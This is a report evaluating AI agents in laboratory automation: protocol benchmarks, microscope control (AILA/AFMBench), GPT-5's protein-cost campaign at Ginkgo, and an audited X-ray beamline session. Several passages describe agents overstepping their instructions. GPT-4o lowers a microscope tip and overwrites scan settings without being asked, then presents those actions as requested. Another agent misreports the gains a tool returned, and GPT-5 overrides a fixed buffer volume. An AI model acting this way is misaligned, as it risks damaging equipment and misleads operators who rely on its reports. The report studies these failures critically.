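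Self-correction was either guided or unguided. In guided checks, a model went through a fixed list of items, such as units, plate sizes and delays, one at a time. This improved the steps. In unguided checks, o3-mini reviewed the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times. The error in amounts fell by 37% in a single agent without reasoning and by more than half in the other groups, but the score for steps dropped because the reviewer added unnecessary steps for adding water. Because o3-mini reviewed even the procedures GPT-4o had written, much of the gain may come from the stronger model rather than the form of the check.

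Extra reading material could also make protocols worse. Panapitiya and colleagues gave some teams three similar procedures from earlier experiments. This raised a plain team's score for steps by 0.044. In a team with tools and guided checks, it lowered that score by 0.024 and raised the error in amounts by 0.028, about as large as the best configuration's entire error. The researchers suggest that retrieved examples can bring in irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

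All these scores are for written amounts. All five experiments passed a dry run, in which the robot's arms do not move, and the researchers ran the first two on Big Kahuna. They report no failed attempts at the other three, so R&D World's figure of two out of five is weak evidence that the robot could not finish the rest.

### What human reviewers caught and missed

Panapitiya and colleagues also tested the best configuration with three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry. These participants answered the agent's questions but were told not to volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the protocols were less accurate than those from the automatic runs, in which the agent was only told to use its judgment. The researchers blame unclear or ambiguous answers. Clarifying questions therefore seem useful only if the person answering knows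 the chemistry.

A systems engineer who knew the robot well did much better. This expert could correct anything, and the protocols improved in most of the experiments. In one case the agent had left density out of its calculations and mentioned this in its output table. The expert noticed the remark, which a novice might have overlooked, and had the agent recalculate every volume.

The same expert missed several errors in routine but important settings. The agent omitted stirring commands from the one-plate synthesis, assigned caps and stir rates to the wrong plates in the next experiment, and set a stir rate of zero in the timed synthesis. Panapitiya and colleagues think that such details are easy to miss when a reviewer is concentrating on the chemicals. With only one expert, it is impossible to tell how common these oversights are. A simple program could flag such omissions, for example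 by listing every heated plate that has no stir rate.

Some steps were missing because the request did not mention them. About half of the procedures omitted a final cooling step to 25 °C when the request left it out, and almost none did when the request included it. Writing a fuller request is probably the easiest correction.

### Newer models and missing steps

Recent models make few mistakes when a protocol states its quantities. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 manuals for ELISA kits, which use antibodies to measure a substance in a well plate. The models extracted the steps, and fixed rules turned them into robot commands. GPT-5 scored 0.998 out of 1 against experts' labels, GPT-4.1 scored 0.931, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.069. The task resembles the PRISM task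 with the volumes given, since the models mostly had to copy numbers correctly.

A second model then checked each translation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after up to three attempts. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the checker, scores hardly changed because those models approved faulty translations too readily. Choi and colleagues conclude that correction works when the feedback comes from another model, but their results show that this is not enough, since GPT-5 was also of little use when it checked other models' work.

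*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) found that models writing laboratory protocols repeatedly omitted steps, added unnecessary ones and put steps in the wrong order. In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested in *LabCompiler* whether newer models could repair such faults. They introduced one error into each of 2,000 sound biological protocols and asked the models to identify the type of error and correct it. Two other language models graded the repairs from 0 to 100, giving half marks for partial repairs, and experts scored 30% of the responses to check the grading.

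| Error introduced | GPT-5.6 Sol, type identified | GPT-5.6 Sol, repair score | Claude Opus 5, type identified | Claude Opus 5, repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 79.6% | 39.0 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 72.6% | 52.6 | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Mismatch between distant steps | 48.4% | 55.3 | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2% | 26.8 | 47.4% | 25.3 |

Both models usually recognised that a step was missing, but a repair score of 39 means that they restored it fully in at most 39% of cases. A model can often resolve a mismatch, such as preparing reagents for fewer samples than the protocol later uses, from the text itself, but it has to supply a deleted operation and its quantities from general knowledge. The low scores for vague instructions are harder to interpret, because if a protocol calls for "an appropriate amount of buffer", the best response may be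 to ask the scientist, and the grading would presumably count that as leaving the error unresolved.

LabCompiler repeatedly diagnoses, repairs and verifies a protocol, and can draw on a memory of earlier corrections. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it identified 93.8% of the deleted steps but scored only 44.4 for repairing them. Li and colleagues also tested it on 259 real errors that experts had corrected in protocols by student teams in the iGEM synthetic biology competition. It identified the type of error in 76.8% of cases and scored 55.5 for repair, compared with 43.6% and 39.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone.

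Scientists also adapt error-free protocols to new experiments, and one changed volume can affect many later steps. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts fell short of the maximum score, so bad luck in a single run does not explain all the lost marks.

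## Agents tested on a working atomic force microscope

A few groups have let agents run real hardware and counted the failures. One of the largest tests used an atomic force microscope. This instrument maps a surface by dragging a sharp tip across it and measuring the forces on the tip, as Alsteens, Meyer and colleagues explain in *Atomic force microscopy from nanoscale imaging to holistic exploration*.

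The tip sits at the end of a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam. When the tip meets a bump, the beam bends, and a controller raises or lowers the tip until the bend returns to a chosen value, the setpoint. These height corrections form the image. The controller calculates each correction as P·*e* + I·∫*e* d*t* + D·d*e*/d*t*, where *e* is the difference between the measured bend and the setpoint, and P, I and D are gains the operator chooses. The tip fails to follow the surface if the gains are too low, and the controller amplifies electrical noise if they are too high. Operators can check the gains by scanning each line forwards and backwards and comparing the two profiles, which should match.

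An agent has to lower the tip onto the surface without crashing it, choose the scan settings, tune the gains and then analyse an image that may contain a false slope. The software accepts a wide range of values for most settings, including many bad ones. A blunted tip spoils every later image. Sullivan and Grutter (2026) say that slow experiments and the need for expert knowledge hold back this family of microscopes.

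### AILA and AFMBench

*Automated Atomic Force Microscopy Using Large Language Models* introduced the agent system AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant) and its test, AFMBench, in 2024. Mandal, Soni and colleagues published the full results in *Nature Communications* in October 2025. Their paper, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, compared four models, all released by the end of 2024.

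In AILA, a planner reads the request and passes it to one of two agents. The AFM Handler controls the microscope, using one tool to retrieve example code from the instrument's documentation and another to run the Python scripts it writes. The Data Handler analyses saved images and can call a tool that tunes the gains. An agent writes "NEED HELP" when it needs the other agent and "FINAL ANSWER" when it has finished, and ordinary software routes the work by looking for these exact phrases. The models received only text, so they had to analyse the images with code.

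If a script raises an error, the agent receives the message and can try again, up to 20 times. If the script runs cleanly, AILA treats the outcome as final, so the agent gets no feedback on failures that don't raise an error.

AFMBench has 100 tasks, of which 69 need more than one tool and 17 need both agents. Simple tasks include withdrawing the tip or setting the image width to 200 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A harder one is to take an image with particular gains and then find the height of its highest point. Only 66 tasks involve the AFM Handler, and many of the others use saved image files, although Mandal and colleagues describe all the tasks as physical. Each model attempted every task three times. People then checked the microscope's software and the logs, and gave one point for a correct result and half a point for a partly correct one.

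### What went wrong

| Model | Success rate | Trials with an error | Main errors, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 29% | Code 21.7%, instructions 5.7%, wrong agent 1.3%, wrong tool 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 51.6% | Wrong agent 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3% | 60.6% | Code 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8% | 66.6% | Code 32.0%, wrong agent 27.3%, instructions 7.0%, wrong tool 0.3% |

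The error shares come from the *Nature Communications* version. An earlier preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), gives 15% for GPT-4o's failures to follow instructions, which would bring its total to 38% instead of the stated 29%. The published figure of 5.7% gives the correct total. GPT-4o's success and error rates still add up to less than 100%, probably because partly correct trials earned half points. If so, about 59% of its trials were fully correct and 12% partly correct.

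The graders assigned each failed trial a single cause, checking first for a wrong agent, then a wrong tool, then faulty code. Claude's 28.3% may therefore mask coding errors it would have made if it had reached that step.

Three-quarters of GPT-4o's failures were coding errors, even though the agent could retrieve working examples. In one log, the user asked the agent to rotate the image by 20 degrees and then capture it. The agent ran only the line that set the rotation, omitting the lines that connect to the microscope, and received an error. It correctly explained the mistake and said it would fix the code, but stopped without doing so. Inagaki and colleagues' repair loop would have prompted the model for a new script, whereas AILA left it to the agent to try again.

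Mandal and colleagues also demonstrated longer experiments, including tuning the gains on a calibration grid. The language model only had to call a tool that ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best settings. The algorithm took 45 images in about 19 minutes and raised the similarity between forward and backward scans to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity had initially been between 0.39 and 0.77.

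The agent was less reliable at reporting the tool's result. In the log of a similar run on graphite, the tool returned a P gain of 177 and an I gain of 8,338, but the agent told the user they were 209 and 6,623. The log is abridged, so a missing step might explain the difference. Otherwise this is a silent failure, and anyone who copied the gains from the agent's message would have set the microscope wrongly.

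### Materials knowledge and instrument control

Claude had consistently beaten other models on earlier tests of materials-science knowledge, but here it scored almost 20 points below GPT-4o. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowing the subject does not translate into the ability to run experiments. They had at first suspected their software, so they tried Claude on ten tasks using the Model Context Protocol, a different way of connecting models to tools. Claude scored 37% with the protocol and 43% with the original software, a difference of about two trials in thirty.

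The results by task support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, that Claude could operate the microscope nearly as well as GPT-4o but was much worse at deciding which agent should do the work. On the fifty tasks that required only the instrument's documentation, such as changing a setting, Claude scored 85.3% and GPT-4o 88.3%. These tasks contributed about 43 of the 45.7 points in Claude's overall score. None of Claude's successful runs used the Data Handler, and in the logs it sent image analysis to the agent that controls the microscope.

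GPT-4o also struggled with calculation and image analysis. It scored 56.7% on tasks that needed only calculation, 33.3% on those that needed only image analysis, and 23.3% on those that needed both image analysis and the documentation.

### Actions nobody asked for

GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in about 17 of its 300 trials. In some of these, it took extra actions on the microscope, which Mandal and colleagues call sleepwalking. In one case, the user asked the agent to change the cantilever type in the software. The agent did so, then lowered the tip to the surface and scanned an image. Its final message reported all three actions as if the user had requested them.

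This could damage a real instrument. Selecting a cantilever type in the software does not change the cantilever itself, so a person may select the new type just before fitting the new cantilever by hand. If the tip comes down while the old cantilever is still in place, the microscope may press too hard, blunting the tip or scratching the sample.

In another case, an agent overwrote settings that it had not been asked to change. Mandal and colleagues published the log in an earlier supplement. The user had asked only for a scan to start. The agent retrieved example code that included an instruction, in a comment, to update only the requested parameters. It instead copied the example values, overwriting the scan size, the setpoint and two gains, and then lowered the tip and started the scan. Lowering the tip was defensible because a scan needs the tip at the surface, but overwriting the settings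 was not, since an operator who had carefully prepared a small scan would have received a different image. The new P gain was 3,100, about twelve times the value that the genetic algorithm found best on the calibration grid, although another sample might need different gains.

Mandal and colleagues suggest that the agents act from memory instead of following the request, but their own prompt could also explain the behavior. The AFM Handler's standing instructions for capturing an image are to set the parameters, approach the tip if directed to, and scan. In both cases the agent's extra actions follow that procedure. If the prompt is the cause, rewording it might remove much of the problem, but nobody seems to have tested this.

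The grading was also strict, because any extra step made a trial incorrect. In one run the agent had to capture an image and calculate friction, but the scan contained no friction data. The agent switched the microscope to a mode that records friction and advised a new scan. A technician might well have done the same, although it would have been better to ask first.

As a safeguard, the team left hazardous operations such as laser alignment out of the documentation that AILA can retrieve. This would not have prevented either of the unrequested tip approaches, because lowering the tip is routine. Leaving an operation out of the documentation also does not block it, since the code tool runs whatever Python it receives. The team decided against having a person review risky actions because waiting for approval would slow the experiments.

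Later systems limit the model's control of the motors more strictly. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works with a related microscope, which applies a voltage through the tip and measures how the material responds. The agent decides what kind of region to measure next, while fixed algorithms choose the exact coordinates, check the limits and move the tip. The agent can still request an unnecessary measurement, but it cannot send the tip outside those limits.

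### How much the wording matters

Mandal and colleagues gave GPT-4o five versions of a request to measure friction on graphite at several setpoints. They report one result for each.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Detailed description | Completed |
| Numbered steps | Completed |
| Short description | Wrong experiment |
| Detailed, without the two routing phrases | Partly completed |
| Detailed, with the routing phrases in lower case | Partly completed |

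They treat this as evidence that small changes to a prompt can make language models fail. But in the last two cases, the second agent never received the work. The routing software looks for "NEED HELP" in capitals, so a model that copied the lower-case wording from the request would presumably have received no help. A looser text match might fix this without changing the model.

The short request was itself flawed, because it asked for setpoints from 0.2 to 1.2 volts in steps of 0.4, which never land on 1.2. The version with numbered steps had a similar mismatch and still succeeded, so the mismatch cannot fully explain the failure. Stating every setpoint and action would probably help, as fuller requests did for AutoLabs.

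Newer systems still vary between runs. When Slautin and colleagues had their agent analyse the same image repeatedly, it usually chose the same physical features but often wrote different code to locate them, producing different maps. An experiment guided by those maps could measure different spots each time.

### One agent or several

On ten AFMBench tasks, GPT-4o scored 70% with AILA's team of agents and 58% as a single agent with direct access to all the tools. Mandal and colleagues conclude that teams systematically do better, because dividing the tools among agents leaves each with fewer similar ones to confuse. The other three models showed little difference between the two setups.

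Ten tasks are too few for such a general conclusion. Each was attempted three times, so the difference of 12 percentage points amounts to fewer than four trials, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

A larger comparison found no consistent advantage for teams. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) tested agents for X-ray microscopes made by their employer, Zeiss. They used five models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. On 15 shared tests, single agents and pairs had a similar range of pass rates, but single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) per test. Adding a third agent did not consistently help. A software incompatibility affected Opus 4.5 in the teams, which may have made teams look worse.

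The pairs more often exceeded the limits on time or number of actions. Johnson and Abshire connect this with AILA's tendency to continue after the task was effectively complete. Exceeding a limit is weaker evidence of sleepwalking than an unrequested tip approach, because an agent can also exceed a limit by working inefficiently on the right task. Single agents more often failed because they completed a task without using the exact tool the test required, which may not be a fault.

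### Microscope agents in 2026

Nobody appears to have rerun AFMBench with a model from 2026, so its scores describe older models and are not reliable estimates of how often a current agent would fail.

The most similar large benchmark suggests that operating an instrument has become much easier for agents than interpreting its data. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 37 tasks built from real physics measurements. In one, the agent images a crystal with an atomic force microscope and measures the height of its atomic steps. The instruments were virtual and mostly replayed recorded data. Across 1,850 runs with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex, agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysis. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of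 the missing elements, and errors in quantitative analysis for about 36%.

Opus 4.6's analysis score rose from 46% to 79% when Cai and colleagues gave it clean data and removed the measurement stage. Much of its weakness therefore came from having to measure and analyse in one session. The long record of tool calls may have interfered with its analysis, or the model may have collected poor data. GPT-4o's low scores on combined tasks fit this pattern. But the virtual microscopes had no tip to crash and did not reproduce every kind of drift, so operating errors may not be such a small share on real hardware.

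Johnson and Abshire used hardware for their final tests, in which an agent centred a plastic cube, measured it, scanned it and counted its internal defects. The agent moved the microscope more reliably than it counted defects. It moved the microscope by calling tested tools that accounted for the instrument's calibration, but wrote new code each time it counted defects. This is a good reason to turn repeated calculations into fixed tools, whichever model is in use.

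The closest hardware test of frontier models comes from *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, July 2026). The test used a microscope that measures a tiny electric current between a sharp tip and the sample. The researchers deliberately spoiled the tip, and the agent had to restore it by pressing it gently into the surface or applying voltage pulses. Nobody can see the atoms at the end of the tip or predict what a pulse will do to them. In one run, the first of two identical pulses made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

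A human operator first taught the agent the procedure and corrected its mistakes. In one case, the agent used a valid command to change a setting gradually, which unintentionally made each contact with the surface far too long. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol restored a tip in 71 minutes without further help. Claude Opus 5 restored another in 116 minutes, even though the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed, which the prompt had disclosed. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini failed with the same prompt. An expert confirmed both successes from the images, but two runs are too few to establish a failure rate.

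The agents had more trouble with faults that nobody had told them about. When the motor first jammed, the agent noticed odd behaviour but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it, so it commanded longer moves. It recognised only later that it could not infer how far the tip had moved from the number of steps it had commanded. The operator then disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage, but the next 6,000 steps still moved the tip only about 6.5 nm. Even a better model cannot reliably measure that distance by counting commands. The agent could not have raised the voltage itself, because the researchers had disabled that control for safety.

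## Error records from real experimental campaigns

Benchmarks such as AFMBench count an agent's failures on set tasks, but working laboratories use agents to get results, and errors are recorded only if someone notices them and writes them down. One of the fullest records comes from a campaign in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a campaign to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of inside living ones. The team tested it on a green fluorescent protein, whose glow is easy to measure, and reported a cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the best published figure. The campaign took six months and six rounds of experiments, on 480 plates of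 384 wells each.

### Who did what

GPT-5 designed the plates. For each plate, it chose 78 mixtures, each repeated in four wells, and listed the amount of every ingredient in each mixture. It also analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and suggested new ingredients.

Ginkgo's staff did nearly everything else. They wrote all the instrument protocols, made the cell extract and stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the runs remotely. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that people also chose the scientific objective and set the limits on the experiments. Staff retested the best mixtures by hand in 2 mL tubes, and the record cost comes from reactions in tubes of that size.

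GPT-5 therefore never wrote a pipette command, so it could not have hallucinated one. Although the campaign is good evidence about GPT-5's plate designs, it only weakly indicates how well the model could have run the instruments.

### The schema between GPT-5 and the robots

Every design had to match a schema, a formal description of a valid plate, which Ginkgo's programmers wrote with the Python data-validation library Pydantic. The schema covered the plate's layout, its controls, and the number of replicates of each mixture. It also required each ingredient to be in stock and used in an allowed volume. Ginkgo's software then converted valid designs into instrument runs.

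Each reaction had a total volume of 20 µL. The robots added 2 µL of a base buffer, 2 µL of DNA and 5 µL of cell extract to every reaction, which left 11 µL for the ingredients that GPT-5 chose. The public code, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes an example well with 17 ingredients. It lists their amounts without units, including 1,200 for ribose (a sugar) and 600 for water. The amounts add up to 11,000, which matches 11 µL if the amounts are in nanolitres (thousandths of a microlitre).

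Some designs failed validation, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as each round needed. In four of the six rounds, the team also scored the valid designs and selected among them. In the first three rounds, the scorer was another language model playing a senior scientist. In the last, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written.

Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write the instrument protocols. They argue that this kept the model working on the biology instead of "writing, attempting to run, and debugging" robot protocols. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that validation kept out experiments that look plausible in text but no robot can carry out.

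Using a schema was a sensible choice for a campaign that aimed to make protein cheaper. The simulator studies show that a model can use many attempts on labware names, and on real equipment a script that runs but does the wrong thing also uses up reagents, which cost more than staff in this kind of laboratory. But a schema enforces only the rules that somebody thought to write, and two flawed designs passed this one.

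### The overfilled plate

In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 µL of base buffer to make room for more of the other ingredients. The reaction still totaled 20 µL in the design, but its actual volume was higher.

Smith and colleagues do not give the size of the excess, but suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a design cuts the buffer to 1 µL in a 20 µL reaction. The dispenser still puts 2 µL of buffer into every well, so the reaction comes to 21 µL. The chosen ingredients are then about 5% weaker than the design states, and the buffer is nearly twice as strong. Anyone comparing this plate with others would be comparing recipes that the robot had not made. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent a repeat.

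A magazine account may describe the same incident. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, OpenAI's Joy Jiao recalls that when GPT-5 gained access to new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as possible and set the amount of water to a negative number. Technicians noticed the problem but ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. Both accounts involve making room for extra ingredients and end with too much liquid, but the preprint names the buffer instead of water and lists the flaw among those discovered after the run. The published total of two flawed plates is too low if these were separate incidents. If they were the same one, a person may have noticed the error in time to stop the plate.

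### The unit-conversion error

The other flaw came from code that GPT-5 wrote to convert nanolitres to microlitres. There are 1,000 nanolitres in a microlitre, so the code should have divided by 10³. It divided by 10⁶. Take the 1,200 nL of ribose in Ginkgo's example well:

- Correct conversion: 1,200 / 10³ = 1.2 µL
- GPT-5's conversion: 1,200 / 10⁶ = 0.0012 µL

The second figure is a thousand times too small. It would be correct in millilitres, so this kind of slip is easy to make and hard to spot in a line of code.

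According to Smith and colleagues, every well on the resulting plate contained only glucose and ribose. They presumably mean the ingredients GPT-5 chose, since the robots add buffer, DNA and extract by a fixed routine. Without the building blocks of nucleic acids, the reactions made no protein. The published account does not explain why only those two sugars remained.

This was a silent failure because the instruments processed the whole plate and the plate reader correctly measured no protein. A schema could catch a similar design, but requiring nucleic acid building blocks in every well would block useful experiments, since part of GPT-5's job was to find out which expensive ingredients it could replace or leave out. A warning when all 78 mixtures lack these building blocks would have almost no downside. Smith and colleagues mention a new rule only for the overfilled plate.

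They call both flaws hallucinations, but neither is a hallucinated command. Both produced wrong volumes, which simulators also tend to miss.

### What "less than 1%" counts

Two of the 480 plates were flawed (0.4%), and Smith and colleagues correctly describe this rate as less than 1%. With only two flawed plates, though, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 1.5%, so the same system's rate could plausibly exceed 1% over a longer campaign. The 480 plates also exclude about 100 of the 580 that OpenAI includes in its total.

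The larger problem is that the error rate covers only designs that had already passed the schema. GPT-5 generated twice as many designs as the team needed, so close to half could have failed validation without delaying the work, and the published rate would not include those failures. If one design in ten had failed, GPT-5's own error rate would have been more than twenty times the rate for executed plates. The low rate therefore reflects GPT-5 and the schema together, and Smith and colleagues give the schema part of the credit.

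The rate also includes only flaws that somebody discovered, and both were conspicuous. A thousandfold error in one ingredient of one mixture would be much harder to notice, because it would look like a poor recipe. In the last round, for example, mixtures without potassium phosphate made very little protein. If a conversion error had removed the phosphate from a single mixture, the low reading would have seemed to come from the other ingredients. Many mixtures in a search like this perform badly for ordinary chemical reasons, so a few failures caused by wrong volumes could easily go unnoticed.

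In this campaign, which used a strict schema and fixed instrument protocols, conspicuous design errors were rare enough to have little effect on a project of its size. The frequency of smaller errors is unknown.

### Scatter, precipitates and stock solutions

Physical problems affected far more plates than the two design flaws did. In its notebook entries on the first round, GPT-5 wrote that replicates of the same mixture varied too much. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was above 40%. With four replicates, a variation of 40% leaves the average uncertain by about 20% (40% divided by √4), so a mixture that was truly 15% better than another could easily have measured worse.

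Ginkgo's staff traced the scatter to the stock solutions. Some were too concentrated for the acoustic dispenser, which moves tiny droplets with sound, so the staff diluted them to make the transfers larger and more accurate. Other ingredients were coming out of solution, so they replaced one carbohydrate with a shorter-chained version and raised the pH of the tyrosine stock to 12. They tested for precipitation and dispensing errors by hand. After these changes, the median variation fell to 17%, and 90% of the plates first screened were below 30%. With 17% variation, the average of four replicates is uncertain by about 8.5%.

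The drawback of dilution is that a weaker stock takes up more of the 11 µL available in each well. Lack of room also led GPT-5 to override the buffer volume in the overfilled plate.

GPT-5 recognised the symptom here, but people found and fixed the causes, partly because of the data the model was given. In the first three rounds it received only protein yields, from which it could tell that replicates disagreed but not whether the cause was a precipitate or a badly aimed droplet. From the fourth round, the team also sent it raw fluorescence readings, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times. The incubation times mattered because an incubation planned for 20 hours could take 30 when the laboratory was busy.

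Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra information about the runs. The team had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the preprint describing the record it was trying to beat, and had switched to a new DNA template and a better cell extract.

Results also still varied widely between replicates. When Smith and colleagues tested their best mixtures in eight replicates on 384-well plates, one averaged 0.72 grams of protein per litre with a standard deviation of 0.38 (53% of the mean), and another averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.58 (74%). The claim of a nearly threefold improvement over the earlier record in plates depends on the 0.72 figure, so it is less secure than the result in tubes, where the same mixture varied by only 6%.

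OpenAI acknowledges that the project needed people to improve protocols and handle reagents. For example, the tyrosine in the stock solutions did not stay dissolved at the old pH, and no change to a plate design file could have prevented that.

### Jams and spills at Berkeley

Other laboratories report failures that are easier to notice. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (July 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and X-ray powders overnight and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. The work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

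The equipment detects these failures, and a person repairs them. They would presumably happen whatever software chose the experiments. The article does not report how often they occur or how often the student can solve them remotely. The second figure would be worth knowing, since a spilled powder usually needs somebody in the room.

A more serious problem at the A-Lab set off no alarm. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. As far as the article describes it, this was a failure of interpretation, not execution. Still, it shows that a laboratory can run smoothly and produce results that only outsiders, reading the paper months later, find reason to doubt.

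### Hundreds of corrections at an X-ray beamline

A much more complete record comes from a beamline, an experimental station that uses the intense X-rays from a particle accelerator. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, totalling more than 50 active hours. One scientist directed agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as they mapped the structure of thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent coordinated the others, which operated the beamline, analysed the data, steered the measurements and drew live maps of the results.

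The researchers kept every message. Afterwards they had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, go through the transcripts and identify each correction, meaning a point at which somebody showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. It found 87 in the first session, 162 in the second and 143 in the third. Added together, they break down as follows:

| Participant | Introduced the error | Caught it | Reported the fix |
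|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Other agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Nobody credited | 36 | 0 | 247 |
| Total | 392 | 392 | 392 |

The audit credited no one with a fix in 247 cases. In 146 of these, only a belief was wrong, so there was nothing to repair. In another 89, the message that corrected the error also reported the fix. The remaining 12 needed a repair, but no message reports one.

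The agents caught about 85% of the errors in this record and made almost all the repairs credited to anyone. This is nearly the reverse of the Ginkgo campaign, where people made the repairs. The likely reason is that more than half of the corrections at the beamline concerned software and coordination, and the agents could edit the code themselves. Agents had no similar way to fix a blocked dispenser or a cloudy stock solution.

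The scientist caught only 57 errors, but some were silent failures that the agents had missed. In the third session, the minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed that the software held this value. But the value had no effect on where the beamline measured, and the scientist noticed on a live map that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that steered the measurements then found the fault in its code and corrected it. The scientist also spotted orientations that the analysis had fitted where the data had no valid peak.

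The agents also caught errors made by the scientist. The lead agent noticed that one value the scientist gave was wrong by a factor of ten, and the analysis agent confirmed the error. On another occasion, the analysis agent used a calibration sample to show that the scientist had given an inaccurate distance to the detector.

The agent that operated the beamline showed less sign of the unrequested actions that GPT-4o took on the atomic force microscope. It was so cautious that it asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. Luthra and colleagues also kept the usual motor limits, and the scientist could disconnect the agents at any time by closing one program.

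The counts are approximate. Two OpenAI models rechecked the chains of events behind the audit and confirmed 79–94% of them, while a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. The sessions involved only one scientist at one beamline, and the table omits errors that nobody caught.

### Why published error rates are hard to compare

The beamline record has 392 corrections from about 50 hours of work, while the Ginkgo record has two flawed plates from six months. The records count different kinds of error, so this gap doesn't show that the beamline agents were far less reliable. The beamline audit included typing mistakes, rough estimates and misread results that somebody corrected within minutes, whereas the Ginkgo count includes only fundamental design flaws that survived validation and reached the robots. An audit of all GPT-5's rejected designs and intermediate code might have produced a count much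 closer to the beamline's.

Reporting bias probably makes published campaigns look more reliable than typical ones. A laboratory whose agent wasted several months of reagents has little reason to write a paper about it. Even in successful projects, staff fix many small faults on the spot, and few of those are interesting enough to publish. The Ginkgo preprint was written entirely by current or former employees of Ginkgo and OpenAI, which paid for the work. Ginkgo also had a commercial interest in the result, because it opened its robotic laboratory to outside customers in March 2026. The preprint does disclose both flaws, and the schema has been released.

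News reports have a different bias. They favor failures that make good stories, such as a negative volume of water or a student woken by a jammed rack, and rarely include the number of runs that went normally. They help identify what kinds of failure occur and who deals with them, but they are nearly useless for estimating a failure rate.

Full transcripts help reveal some failures. Luthra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of AI systems that carry out research, in which workflow failures were often hard to detect from the finished manuscript and much easier to find with the complete logs and code. A transcript can show a wrong conversion factor in a script, but it can't show that a droplet missed its well unless an instrument recorded the miss.

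To estimate how often silent failures occur, a laboratory would have to check runs that nobody suspects of failing. Ginkgo, for instance, could pick ordinary plates at random, recalculate every volume from the original design and repeat a few reactions by hand. If it found no faults in 60 plates, the true rate would probably be below 5%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 plates, which is a lot of extra work for a team that already has the result it wanted.

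## Checks and cameras tested against planted faults

Rechecking ordinary plates at random would show how often silent failures occur, but only after they have spoiled some plates. Several groups have built checks meant to catch such failures earlier, and tested them with planted faults, which researchers introduce deliberately. Because the researchers know where each fault is, they can count how many the checks miss. Measuring false alarms reliably also requires many runs without faults, and most of these tests had few.

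### Why contamination and failed transfers are silent

A PCR plate normally includes a no-template control, a well with every ingredient except the DNA to be copied (the template). This well should give no signal. *Generating DNA sequence data with limited resources for molecular biology* recommends including this control in every set of reactions so that a laboratory notices contamination before paying for sequencing.

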